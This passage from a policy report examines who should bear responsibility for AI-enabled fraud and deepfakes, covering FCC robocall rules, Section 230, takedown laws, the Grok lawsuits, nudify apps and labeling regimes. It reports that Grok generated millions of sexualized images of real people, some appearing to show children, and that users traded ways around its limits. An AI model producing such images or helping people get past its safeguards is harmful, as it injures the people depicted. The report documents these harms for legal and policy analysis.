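- payment by an untraceable method, such as cryptocurrency

Some warning signs appear only after a carrier has verified a customer. An account may go unused for months and then place a large number of calls, or a supposedly domestic company may send its traffic from a foreign internet address. The FCC asks whether carriers should have to verify a customer again after such changes.

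### Privacy and small carriers

The United States had 471 million retail telephone connections in June 2024. If carriers had to copy an ID for even a modest share of them, they would hold a large store of the documents that impersonators want. A breach could give scammers the names, addresses and telephone numbers they need to make a fake call convincing. Some people also have good reasons to avoid leaving these records, such as a person who buys a prepaid phone while hiding from an abusive partner. The FCC has asked how to protect the data and how to treat prepaid service, but has not settled either question.

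Copies of documents are also weaker evidence than they used to be, because AI can forge them. Calling the number a customer provides, or comparing an address with independent records, may be harder to defeat and less intrusive than storing a picture of a driver's license.

The obvious compromise is to ask little of households and much more of customers who want to make thousands of calls. This would protect most people's privacy and still cover robocallers like Kramer. It would do less about "family in distress" scams, because these may take only a few well-researched calls from an ordinary mobile phone, and the caller looks like any other customer to the carrier.

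Small carriers have objected to the cost of new checks, and WISPA, a trade group for wireless internet providers, has asked the FCC to consider their position. The FCC expects the added costs to be minimal because many carriers already check their customers, but it gives no dollar estimate. Exempting small carriers would leave the rule applying to few companies. The FCC's figures count 3,576 of 3,729 competitive local telephone carriers (96%) as small, a category that can include companies with as many as 1,500 employees.

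It makes more sense to vary the duty by customer. A rural telephone company that serves farms and households would have few high-volume accounts to investigate, while a tiny internet-based carrier that sells only bulk calling would have to investigate nearly all its customers. The FCC is considering such tiers and a later start date for smaller carriers.

### The proposed checks on other carriers

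The second set of proposals, adopted on May 20, concerns upstream carriers. It would drop the words "high volume" from the present rule, so that a carrier would have to take effective measures against all illegal calls from its upstream providers. The FCC groups the required measures into five categories:

1. Collect detailed information directly from the upstream carrier.
2. Review whether that carrier complies with FCC rules, including the duty to file in the database.
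3. Verify that the information is genuine.
4. Monitor the carrier while it remains a customer.
5. Refuse or end service if the carrier is, or is likely to be, a source of illegal calls.

The upstream carrier would have to disclose its name and address, bank details, earlier trading names, everyone who owns at least 10% of the company, and any investigations of its leaders in the past five years. It would also have to disclose whether another carrier had refused or dropped it. The downstream carrier would run these checks before signing or renewing a contract, and again whenever it learned something relevant about the upstream carrier.

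The FCC justifies requiring more scrutiny of carriers than of callers on the grounds that there are far fewer carriers. In April 2026 the database listed 10,872, about one for every 43,000 telephone connections, and each takes traffic directly from only a small number of others. A carrier can reasonably investigate a business partner that may send millions of calls with a thoroughness that would be absurd for a household opening a phone line.

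The same document contains the proposals on attestation, including the plan to let resellers choose the level. The third set, adopted on July 22, would tighten the database's rules, with more demanding filings and stronger barriers to companies the FCC has removed.

None of the three proposals appears to have become a final rule by early December 2026. *Enhancing Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026) proposed the customer checks in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on May 26. Even if the rules were adopted, they would not bring quick results. The FCC suggested that the customer rules take effect six months after their paperwork is approved. It proposed at least a year's notice for the upstream rules, which would give carriers until late 2027 or later to comply with them.

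The FCC did adopt a related measure on November 19, 2026. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports a vote to ban several Chinese telecommunications firms from getting American telephone numbers directly. Internet-based carriers, including those that already have direct access to numbers, will need new national security certifications for it, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. The measure limits which companies can obtain numbers to hand out, but it doesn't set the identity checks that a carrier must run on its callers.

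### What $2,500 a call would have cost Lingo

For breaches of the customer rule, the FCC prefers its proposed base fine of $2,500 a call to a single fine per customer, because the penalty would then rise with the number of calls, and so, it reasons, with the harm. Lingo's proposed fine was for false attestations, at $1,000 a call. If the FCC had instead charged it under the new customer rule, the sum would have depended on which calls it counted:

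| Calls counted | Number | Base fine at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that FCC staff individually verified | 2,000 | $5 million |
| Calls in Lingo's own records | 3,978 | $9.9 million |
| Calls in Lingo's late disclosure, which the FCC did not use | 13,235 | $33.1 million |

The first row is the fairest comparison because it uses the same calls as the FCC's actual proposal. At the new rate, the fine would have been two and a half times what the FCC proposed and five times what Lingo paid to settle. The FCC can adjust a base fine up or down.

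Counting calls is a crude way to measure harm, because a call that takes $20,000 from a victim adds the same $2,500 to the fine as a call that nobody answers. This makes bulk robocalling the main financial risk for a carrier and targeted fraud a minor one.

### Telnyx and the fake FCC calls

The FCC had already tried this rate on Telnyx, which sells internet-based calling to businesses. On the night of February 6, 2024, while the FCC was still investigating the fake Biden calls, someone used two new Telnyx accounts to call more than a dozen FCC staff and some of their relatives, posing as the agency's "Fraud Prevention Team." Telnyx blocked both accounts within 17 hours and voluntarily reported the incident, according to its Supreme Court brief (Telnyx, 2026).

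In February 2025 the FCC proposed fining a voice provider $4,492,500. This was the FCC's first case under its know-your-customer rule, according to a law firm's alert, *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025). Mondaq's *Vague Rules Strictly Enforced* breaks the fine down as $2,500 for each of 1,797 calls, and notes that fining the same amount for each of the two faulty customer checks would have come to $5,000.

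Telnyx collected the account holders' names, email addresses, physical addresses and internet addresses. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Telnyx LLC for Alleged Robocall Violations* (2025), the names and physical addresses were fake, and the FCC faulted Telnyx for doing nothing more to corroborate the information. The FCC also noted that the customer paid in Bitcoin, which can hide a payer's identity, but did not count this as a violation. Even with Telnyx's cooperation, the FCC never identified the person behind the accounts. Traceback can lead to the right carrier and still not identify the caller if the carrier recorded a false name.

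In its response to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability*, Telnyx argued that the FCC was imposing strict liability by treating a scammer's success in getting through as proof that the company's checks were inadequate. This is partly convincing, because the rule required "effective" measures without naming any, and no check stops everyone. But the FCC also faulted Telnyx for not taking a specific and fairly cheap step, testing whether the customer's details were true. A rule that listed the required steps would have made the case easier for both sides to judge.

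Basing the proposed fine on the number of calls did at least reward speed. Over 17 hours the two accounts averaged about 106 calls an hour, so each hour of delay added roughly $264,000. A flat $5,000 fine would have given Telnyx no financial reason to hurry once the accounts were open. But Telnyx reported the incident itself, and the proposed fine may lead another carrier in the same position to block the account without reporting it.

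Telnyx says that it lost many customers after the announcement. The Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspicious calls, also suspended it. Telnyx says in its brief that it was reinstated about a year later, but Communications Daily's *Telnyx* (2025) reported the reinstatement in April 2025, about ten weeks after the proposed fine. The fine was still pending in February 2026, and the FCC does not seem to have announced a decision since. After nearly two years, the leading case on customer checks has produced neither a payment nor a ruling on what the rule requires.

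### Fines that a carrier can decline to pay

On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court made FCC fines a weaker deterrent. AT&T and Verizon had argued that the FCC violated their right to a jury by fining them over their handling of customers' location data. The Court upheld the FCC's procedure 8–1, but only because the fines are not binding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a company has to pay only if the Justice Department sues and wins a trial in which the jury gives no weight to the FCC's findings. The department has five years to sue, and the company owes no interest in the meantime.

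A carrier fined $2,500 a call can therefore refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government thinks the case is worth a trial. The Congressional Research Service says more companies may do so, though a trial is expensive and a public dispute with a regulator can damage a company's reputation. The ruling also helps explain how Kramer has been able to ignore his $6 million fine. The Justice Department has until September 2029 to sue him for it.

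This makes removal from the database the stronger threat, since it takes effect within days and needs no jury. But the FCC could hardly have removed Telnyx, with all its business customers, over two accounts that were open for less than a day. A fine is more proportionate for a large carrier that makes an occasional serious mistake, though the FCC now has a harder time collecting it.

### Removals from the database

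The FCC has often used its power to remove carriers. On November 13, 2026, it removed eight that had failed to respond to multiple traceback requests and gave other carriers two days to block them. Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, reports that the FCC had by then removed more than 1,400 carriers since January 2025.

Most of those removals happened in a single month, and most were for faulty paperwork. In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay. According to its announcement, the FCC removed a first group of 185 on August 6, 2025, and more than 1,200 others later that month. The 185 had all appeared in at least one traceback, either because they had let a suspicious call onto the American network or because they had not responded to the traceback. The FCC did not say this about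 the larger group, which may have included defunct companies and honest ones that made filing errors.

A smaller round in March 2026 had a similar result. The FCC (2026) ordered 35 companies to correct their filings or respond, and 14 did neither. A carrier that ignores a letter threatening its business is probably inactive or unwilling to answer questions, so checking paperwork is a reasonable first filter. But the number of removals is a poor measure of how many illegal calls the FCC has stopped. The database also keeps growing, from 10,872 carriers in April 2026 to more than 11,000 filings in July.

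Evidence about where the calls come from supports this view better. ZipDX, a conference-calling company whose chief executive campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analyzed, and 45 for 90%. Those 45 are about 0.4% of the carriers in the database. ZipDX analyzed only a sample, and its judgment of which calls were illegal may not match a court's. If the pattern holds more widely, removing the few dozen carriers that carry the most illegal calls would do more good than removing a thousand for incomplete forms. That advantage might not last if their owners returned under new names.

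In September 2026 the FCC proposed a scorecard of how well each carrier deals with illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). A scorecard that tracked the same carriers over time could show whether removing a carrier reduced illegal calls or only shifted them to another company.

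## The case for placing the duty on online platforms and app stores

Supporters of platform duties argue that the harm from content such as fake images grows with distribution, which platforms control. Unlike a scam call, which ends when the victim hangs up, a fake image can keep reaching new viewers for years. A social network can remove a post, label it as artificial, stop recommending it or refuse to run it as an advertisement, all without knowing which model made the image or who prompted it.

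The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) collects what victims told the state legislature. One victim, Mallory Jones, described how a man turned her Instagram photos into sexual fakes and posted them on several pornography sites with her name. She did not find out for more than seven months, and each post drew hundreds of thousands of views. According to the same material, more than half of victims don't know who targeted them. These victims can't sue a wrongdoer they can't identify, but they can at least find the site that is showing the image.

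App stores control the supply of AI tools. Apple and Google review apps before listing them and can block all new downloads of an app at once. They also take a share of many apps' sales, so the argument that developers should pay because they profit from misuse applies to the stores too.

No platform can judge everything its users post, so much of the dispute is about when a duty to act should begin. Three laws give very different answers:

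| Law | What triggers a duty | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US) | Nothing, even after a complaint | None | None | None, since it protects platforms from suits |
| Take It Down Act (US) | A valid request from the person shown | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate | Warning letters to a dozen websites |
| Digital Services Act (EU), rules for the largest platforms | Having 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yearly, and before launching a risky feature | 6% of worldwide turnover | A €120 million fine on X, over matters other than AI |

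### Section 230 and what users post

Section 230 is part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* lists what a defendant must show to use it:

1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service," such as a website or app.
2. The claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information at issue.
3. Someone else provided that information.

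A federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a platform keeps its protection even after it receives a complaint. Someone had posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and given the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who knew nothing about them. Like Kathleen Sullivan in the New Hampshire case, Zeran had to deal with the calls. He complained to AOL, more posts appeared, and he sued. The court ruled for AOL, reasoning that if a complaint created liability, a platform would find it safest to delete whatever anyone complained about.

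Section 230's protection extends to app stores. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit accusing Google of advertising its Play Store as safe while it offered fake cryptocurrency apps. The judge found that Section 230 barred the claim, even though it was about Google's own advertising. The plaintiffs may file a revised complaint.

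In August 2026, however, the appeals court for California and other western states held in *California v. Meta* that a platform cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) warns of long and costly lawsuits, and Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt argues that early dismissal was Section 230's main benefit. Meta can afford to wait for a final judgment, but a small forum may have to settle or delete the disputed post even if it would eventually have won.

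### When the platform's own AI made the content

Section 230 covers only information from "another" provider, and the law defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A platform and its user can therefore both be providers of the same post. Courts decide whether a platform is a provider by asking whether it made a "material contribution" to what makes the content unlawful.

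The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site lost protection for requiring people looking for housing to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, but kept it for a blank box in which users wrote whatever they liked. The court said that a site can also lose protection through editing. For example, a site that corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps its protection, but a site that deletes the "not" from a message saying someone did not steal a painting loses it.

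On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg applied this distinction to AI in two cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck*, investors alleged that scammers had typed a basic pitch into Meta's advertising tool, which then generated some of the false text and images. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the new language was Meta's creation, even if the scammers had inspired it. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs, whose likenesses scammers had used, alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. He dismissed that case because the scammers had supplied everything unlawful.

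The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 doesn't cover anything new that a model generates. A narrower reading fits the older cases better. Under that reading, the tool added something unlawful if it made up the promised returns, but not if it only tidied the scammers' grammar.

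The investors in *Bouck* still lost. A federal statute bars many state-law class actions over false statements connected with the sale of securities. The investors got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped write the false statements, but that argument also made their case subject to the statute. The judge dismissed the case in June, and another ruling in July ended two similar suits. The statute covers only securities, so it would not block a suit by someone who bought a fake medicine through an AI-written advertisement.

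Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 early in a case when plaintiffs allege that AI tools contributed to unlawful content. According to the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, no court had explicitly extended the protection to a generative model's output. Techdirt reports that in 2026 a Munich court, applying German law, similarly treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own statements. These developments weaken the defense that a voice generator such as Speechify might raise, though no American appeals court appears to have settled the point.

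### The 48-hour removal rule

The Take It Down Act, under which prosecutors convicted James Strahler, also gives victims a way to get images removed. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to accept removal requests for sexual images published without consent, including AI forgeries. The person shown, or someone acting for them, signs a request that identifies the image and states in good faith that the person shown did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

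Victims cannot sue under this part of the act. They can report a platform that misses the deadline, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains, and the agency can seek a penalty. The FTC sent its warning letters in May, according to Newsroom America, and does not seem to have announced a penalty since.

The rule helps less when an image spreads quickly. Suppose half of a post's eventual views come in the first six hours, half of the remainder in the next six, and so on. If the victim complains at once and the platform takes the full 48 hours, the post will have had 99.6% of those views before it comes down. If each period is 30 days instead of six hours, the figure is 4.5%. The rule should help most in cases like that of Jones, whose images stayed on pornography sites for months, provided that the victim learns of the images. It does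 much less for a teenager whose classmates all see a fake on the same afternoon.

The rule also gives platforms a strong reason to remove lawful images. The act protects a platform that removes something in good faith, even by mistake. If a platform thinks a request has a 1% chance of being valid, and expects the FTC to catch any violation, ignoring the request carries an expected penalty of about $531. Hardly any single post earns that much, so the cheapest policy is to delete the post without reviewing it. Congress limited the damage by applying the rule only to sexual images, which are fairly easy to recognize, whereas a false investment claim may take days to investigate.

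The act covers nudity and sexual conduct but not a fake picture of a woman in a bikini. It also doesn't address the tool that generates the images, so a user whose image is removed can make another.

### Risk assessment under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, to address risks without waiting for a complaint. Each year they must assess "systemic" risks from their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections and to children, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, which can include labeling deepfakes. They must also assess any new feature that is likely to have a critical effect on these risks before they launch it. Outside auditors check their compliance every year.

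Notice matters in Europe too, because a host of any size can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly. But the duty to assess risks can cover a problem that no single removal request would reveal, such as an image editor that can make anyone in a photograph appear naked.

Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission opened its first case against X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2023. It fined X two years later over its paid check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation, into whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, before adding its features to the network. These duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million European users, and a site devoted to sexual deepfakes is unlikely to have that many.

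### Grok as developer, app and platform

In most of the chains described so far, each firm can blame another. Grok's owner is much less able to do so. According to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026), one corporate structure now contains the laboratory that developed the model, the chatbot built on it and the X platform.

Grok offered image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. A study cited in the Minnesota brief estimated that it made about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. That is 190 images a minute. At that rate, Grok would make about 547,000 more during the 48 hours a platform is allowed for removing an image.

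On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon brought the first state lawsuits over these images. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that both rely on consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that the companies:

- left out safeguards that most major developers use, and marketed a "spicy mode"
- instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a child
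- made misleading statements in January about having stopped users from editing real people into revealing clothes, although the standalone app and website still allowed sexualized images
- were slow to act when users openly traded ways around the remaining limits

Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, an order to stop, and the companies' improper gains. The total will depend on what the court counts as a violation.

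In a statement quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), the company blamed its users, saying that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool and that those responsible should be prosecuted. This wrongdoer-only view would be more convincing from a firm that had built in the usual safeguards first. If Virginia can prove its claims about the instructions and the marketing, many users did not need to get around any safeguards.

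Section 230 should protect X when a user posts an image made elsewhere, but it is a poor fit for images that Grok generates. The user supplies an ordinary photograph and a request, and the model adds the nudity that makes the image unlawful. That looks like a material contribution to the illegality, perhaps a clearer one than a voice generator makes when it reads out a scammer's words. The claims about misleading statements are less certain to survive, given the Play Store ruling, although that case differs in that Google was distributing other companies' apps, while Grok's owner was describing its own product.

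Combining the roles also changes which remedy makes sense, because this company could stop generating the images, while a separate platform can only try to remove them after they are posted. After the backlash, the company restricted image generation to paying users, which in Virginia's view "simply made that generation profitable."

Victims have sued as well. Five children have brought a class action over photographs of them, and two Arkansas families have sued over images of their daughters. In September a judge declined to pause or move a proposed class action by women in California, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Unlike Lovo, SpaceX could pay a large judgment. According to the Minnesota brief, it has set aside over half a billion dollars for potential losses from these and other claims.

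### Removing, advertising and suing image-abuse apps

Many smaller companies sell "nudify" apps, whose main purpose is to turn photographs of clothed people into nude images. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported finding 55 apps that could do this in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Apple said it removed 28 of them. Both stores already banned such material, so their rules had not been enough without outside checks. The stores have been more cautious about removing large companies' apps. Three senators asked Apple and Google that same month to remove X and Grok, but both apps stayed up.

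Advertising matters because these apps need a steady supply of new customers. The Minnesota brief quotes one slogan from mainstream social media, "Undress Any Girl You Want." Meta bans such ads, but the researcher Alexios Mantzarlis counted more than 8,000 on Meta's platforms for one service, CrushAI, in the first two weeks of 2025. He found that about 90% of the service's traffic came from Facebook and Instagram. Meta sued the company behind CrushAI in Hong Kong that June, saying the company had repeatedly evaded its ad review process. If that share of traffic is typical, refusing the ads would hurt these businesses more than removing images one by one.

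Governments have also taken legal action against the makers of nudify tools. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024, after the sites had drawn 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000.

Minnesota went further and banned the technology itself, effective August 1, 2026. The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI's bid to block Minnesota's ban on nudify apps* puts the penalty at $500,000 per violation, 200 times what Virginia is seeking under its general law. According to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, Grok's developer sued to block the ban but changed the product in Minnesota before losing its request for a preliminary injunction on September 4. The ban produced compliance faster than most of the measures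 above.

Minnesota's ban may not last. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026), the judge found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, but did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment. Masnick thinks nudify apps deserve shunning, but in Techdirt he calls the law badly drafted and far too broad. Its definition covers realistic images that show an intimate part of an identifiable person not shown in the original image. The definition does not mention consent, so it appears to cover even an image that an adult requests of herself.

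### Free speech and *Kohls v. Bonta*

A duty to remove deceptive content is most dangerous to free speech when the subject is politics. Christopher Kohls makes political parodies under the name "Mr. Reagan." In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice ridiculed her. California passed two election-deepfake laws that September, and Kohls challenged both. Other plaintiffs, including X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee, joined the litigation. Judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025, on different grounds:

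| Statute | Who it applied to | What it required | Why it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2655 | Platforms with at least 1 million users in California | Remove certain deceptive election content near an election, within 72 hours of a report, and label other such content | Section 230 overrode it |
| AB 2839 | Mainly people who distributed such content | Not distribute it, and label parody as manipulated | It violated the First Amendment and was too vague |

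The judge did not need to decide the free-speech question on the platform law. When a state requires a platform to remove users' posts, the first legal obstacle is Section 230. Congress could write an exception into Section 230, but the new rule would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that AB 2839 singled out speech by its subject and viewpoint. The law punished a fake that could harm a candidate but not one that made the candidate look good. It also treated broadcasters and candidates more leniently than people like Kohls. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but held that California could have done it with less restriction.

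California had compared its law to laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment allows. Mendez replied that AB 2839 punished content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, whereas fraud requires that someone relied on the lie or suffered an injury. Labeling requirements didn't save the law either. In an earlier order, he had let a disclosure rule for audio-only fakes stand for the time being, but his final ruling struck down the entire statute.

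His reasoning would still allow narrower laws. A law against deceiving someone out of money would stand because it is a fraud law. A law against knowingly misleading people about how to vote would probably stand too, since the Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that it did not doubt states could prohibit messages intended to do that. Kramer's call, which implied that voting in the primary would use up a vote, comes close to that description. Sexual images may also be easier to regulate. In 2020 Minnesota's highest court upheld a law against sharing real private sexual images without consent, even under strict scrutiny, though the privacy question is somewhat different for fake images.

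Minnesota's election-deepfake law is still in force. It applies to people who share a deepfake they know is fake, intending to harm a candidate or influence an election. A federal judge rejected X's argument that Section 230 overrides the law, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. In February 2026 an appeals court declined to suspend it, but only because a legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask, Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Neither court decided whether the law violates the First Amendment.

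### Calls that no platform hosts

An ordinary telephone call does not pass through a social network or an app store. When a scammer uses a grandson's voice to ask for bail money, there is no post to remove, label or stop recommending. Deleting every recording of the fake Biden call from X would not have prevented any of the 9,581 calls. Even when a scammer calls through WhatsApp, which belongs to a platform company, end-to-end encryption keeps the company from hearing the conversation.

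Platforms can still act before a call. An app store can refuse a cloning app that skips consent checks, and a social network can refuse advertisements that lure people into talking to a scammer. In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to extend its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, or take other action, to address how platforms optimize advertisements. Either step could reach someone posing as a bank employee, but the current rule doesn't cover someone posing as a grandson.

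## The case for dividing duties and losses among all parties

Each firm in the chain sees only part of the misuse. The vendor knows the voice, the carrier knows the phone number and the platform knows the post. Supporters of shared responsibility would therefore give every firm a task suited to what it can see, rather than place the main duty on one firm. They would also set in advance the share of a victim's loss that each firm must bear.

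Proponents would also give banks a share of the duties and losses. A "family in distress" call earns the scammer nothing until the victim pays, and the victim's bank sees the payment before the money leaves. The receiving bank can notice that a new account takes in large sums and empties within minutes. Neither bank knows anything about the voice on the call, but if the scam ends in a bank transfer, they are the last firms that can stop it.

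One reason to have several layers of checks is that together they can stop more scams than any one of them alone. Suppose that a vendor, a carrier and a bank can each stop half of the scams that reach them. One firm acting alone would let through 50 scams in 100, while all three together would let through about 12. The real gain would be smaller, because a group skilled enough to defeat a vendor's consent check is probably also good at opening telephone accounts and coaching victims past a bank's warnings.

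Fixing each party's share of the loss also lets firms estimate what neglect will cost them and lets victims know whom to ask for the money. Without fixed shares, a victim has to prove which firm was at fault while the firms blame one another.

Governments have tried dividing duties and dividing losses, but separately. China and California divide the duty to label AI-generated content. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union divide losses from scams, whether or not the scammer used AI.

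### China's labeling measures

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which the AI-law archive AGORA publishes in English, took effect on September 1, 2025. They require two kinds of label. People can see or hear an explicit label, such as a caption on an image or a spoken notice in a recording. An implicit label sits in the file's metadata, where software can read it, and records which service made the content and a reference number. The measures assign four sets of duties:

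- The service that generates the content adds the labels. The duty to add an explicit label covers content that might mislead the public, including imitated voices.
- A platform checks the metadata of what users post and adds a visible warning. The wording depends on the evidence: the content is AI-generated if the metadata shows it, may be if only the user says so, and is suspected to be if the platform has detected other traces.
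- An app store asks whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, checks the app's labeling materials.
- A user who posts AI-generated content declares it and uses the platform's labeling function.

Nobody may maliciously remove, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

These tasks depend on one another, since a platform can read a generator's metadata only if both use the same format. Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes the mandatory national standard that sets this format and also specifies the width of a visible watermark. The tasks also overlap, so if a user posts a fake without declaring it, the platform should still find the metadata.

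If the metadata is missing too, the platform has to rely on its own detection, which is the weakest part of the system. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that Yu, who heads the technology bureau of China's internet regulator, said the regulator did not make detection mandatory because it wanted to keep costs manageable. The article adds that the metadata names only the most recent platform to spread a file. Investigators therefore can't use it to trace a fake through every platform that carried it, as they can trace a phone call from carrier to carrier.

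The measures also let a user ask for content without an explicit label. The service must first set out the user's duties in its terms, and must keep logs for at least six months. A scammer could lawfully get a recording without an explicit label, though the police could later ask the service who had requested it. The measures give telephone carriers and banks no duties, so if the scammer plays the recording over the phone, the measures require nobody to warn the listener.

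Large companies complied quickly. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) lists the AI developers DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and SenseTime and the social networks Douyin and Xiaohongshu among those that introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools. Yu says labeling has since grown rapidly, but this is a regulator's view of its own rules, and the number of labels could rise without any fall in fraud.

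### California's AI Transparency Act

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) spreads similar work over five kinds of company. An October 2025 amendment delayed the start of the act from January to August 2026 and added the last three rows of this table:

| Company | Task | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a generative AI system with over 1 million monthly users | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free tool that detects the system's output | August 2, 2026 |
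| Licensee of such a system | Keep the system able to add the hidden mark | August 2, 2026 |
| Website that offers AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required marks | January 1, 2027 |
| Platform with over 2 million monthly users | Look for standard data about a file's origin, show it to users, and not knowingly strip it out | January 1, 2027 |
| Maker of cameras, phones or recorders | Mark genuine recordings by default | January 1, 2028, for new devices |

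The developer must write the licensee's duty into their contract. If the developer learns that a licensee has changed the system so that it can no longer add the hidden mark, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The developer is therefore legally required to enforce the duty against the licensee, whereas under an ordinary usage policy it may choose whether to act.

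The penalty for a developer is $5,000 for each day of violation. A developer that learned of a disabled mark on June 1 and revoked the license on July 1 would miss the 96-hour deadline by 26 days and owe $130,000, which is little for a company with millions of users. A licensee that continues after losing its license faces only a court order and the government's legal fees, even though it disabled the mark. The developer also has no duty to inspect its licensees, so it can avoid the deadline by not finding out that a mark has been disabled.

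The rule for download sites is meant to cover open-weight models. It is unclear whether this includes models from developers with fewer than a million users, who have no duty to add marks themselves. If it does not, a small cloning model built for fraud could stay online.

Unlike China, California does not require end users to declare anything, and the EU's AI Act splits labeling between only the provider and the deployer. The trade groups TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association objected to California's amendment, arguing that watermarking and similar techniques were too immature for detailed regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. The cost of this approach depends heavily on how well the marks survive copying. The more basic problem for phone scams is that the California act's definition of a platform excludes telecommunications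 services, so carriers have no duty to look for a mark. The act also does not compensate anyone, since only government lawyers can sue for the penalties.

### Singapore's fixed order

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on December 16, 2024. The country's central bank and its telecommunications regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), run it together. It sets duties for banks and telecom firms and makes a firm that breaks them repay the victim. Mondaq's *Combatting Payment Account Fraud* (2024) describes how the framework decides who bears a loss:

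1. If the bank broke any of its duties, it bears the full loss.
2. If the bank met its duties but the telecom firm broke one, the telecom firm bears the full loss.
3. If both met their duties, the victim bears the full loss.

Lawyers call this a "waterfall." WongPartnership's *Proposed Enhancements to the E-Payments User Protection Guidelines and Shared Responsibility Framework* explains that the second step applies only if the scam arrived by SMS. There is no cap on what a firm may have to pay, and a victim who gets nothing can still take the dispute elsewhere.

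The regulators put banks first because they see banks as the gatekeepers for money leaving an account. IMDA's *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)* gives telecom firms a secondary role, as suppliers of infrastructure that banks use to send official messages and access codes.

The duties are specific. For example, a bank must make anyone who has just activated a digital security token wait 12 hours before making high-risk changes to an account, and must let customers freeze their accounts at any hour. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024), the telecom firms' three duties all concern SMS and include filtering out messages with known malicious links. A firm can usually show from its records whether it did these things, so the parties have less to argue about than under a general duty of care.

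The framework covers only a narrow kind of scam. MariBank's *Shared Responsibility Framework* says the scammer must have posed as a legitimate business or government body and used a digital messaging platform. Typically, a text message leads the victim to a fake bank website, and the scammer uses the password entered there to take the money. Neither regulator appears to have published how much firms have paid under the framework, so there is no evidence yet on whether it has reduced losses.

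### Australia's equal shares

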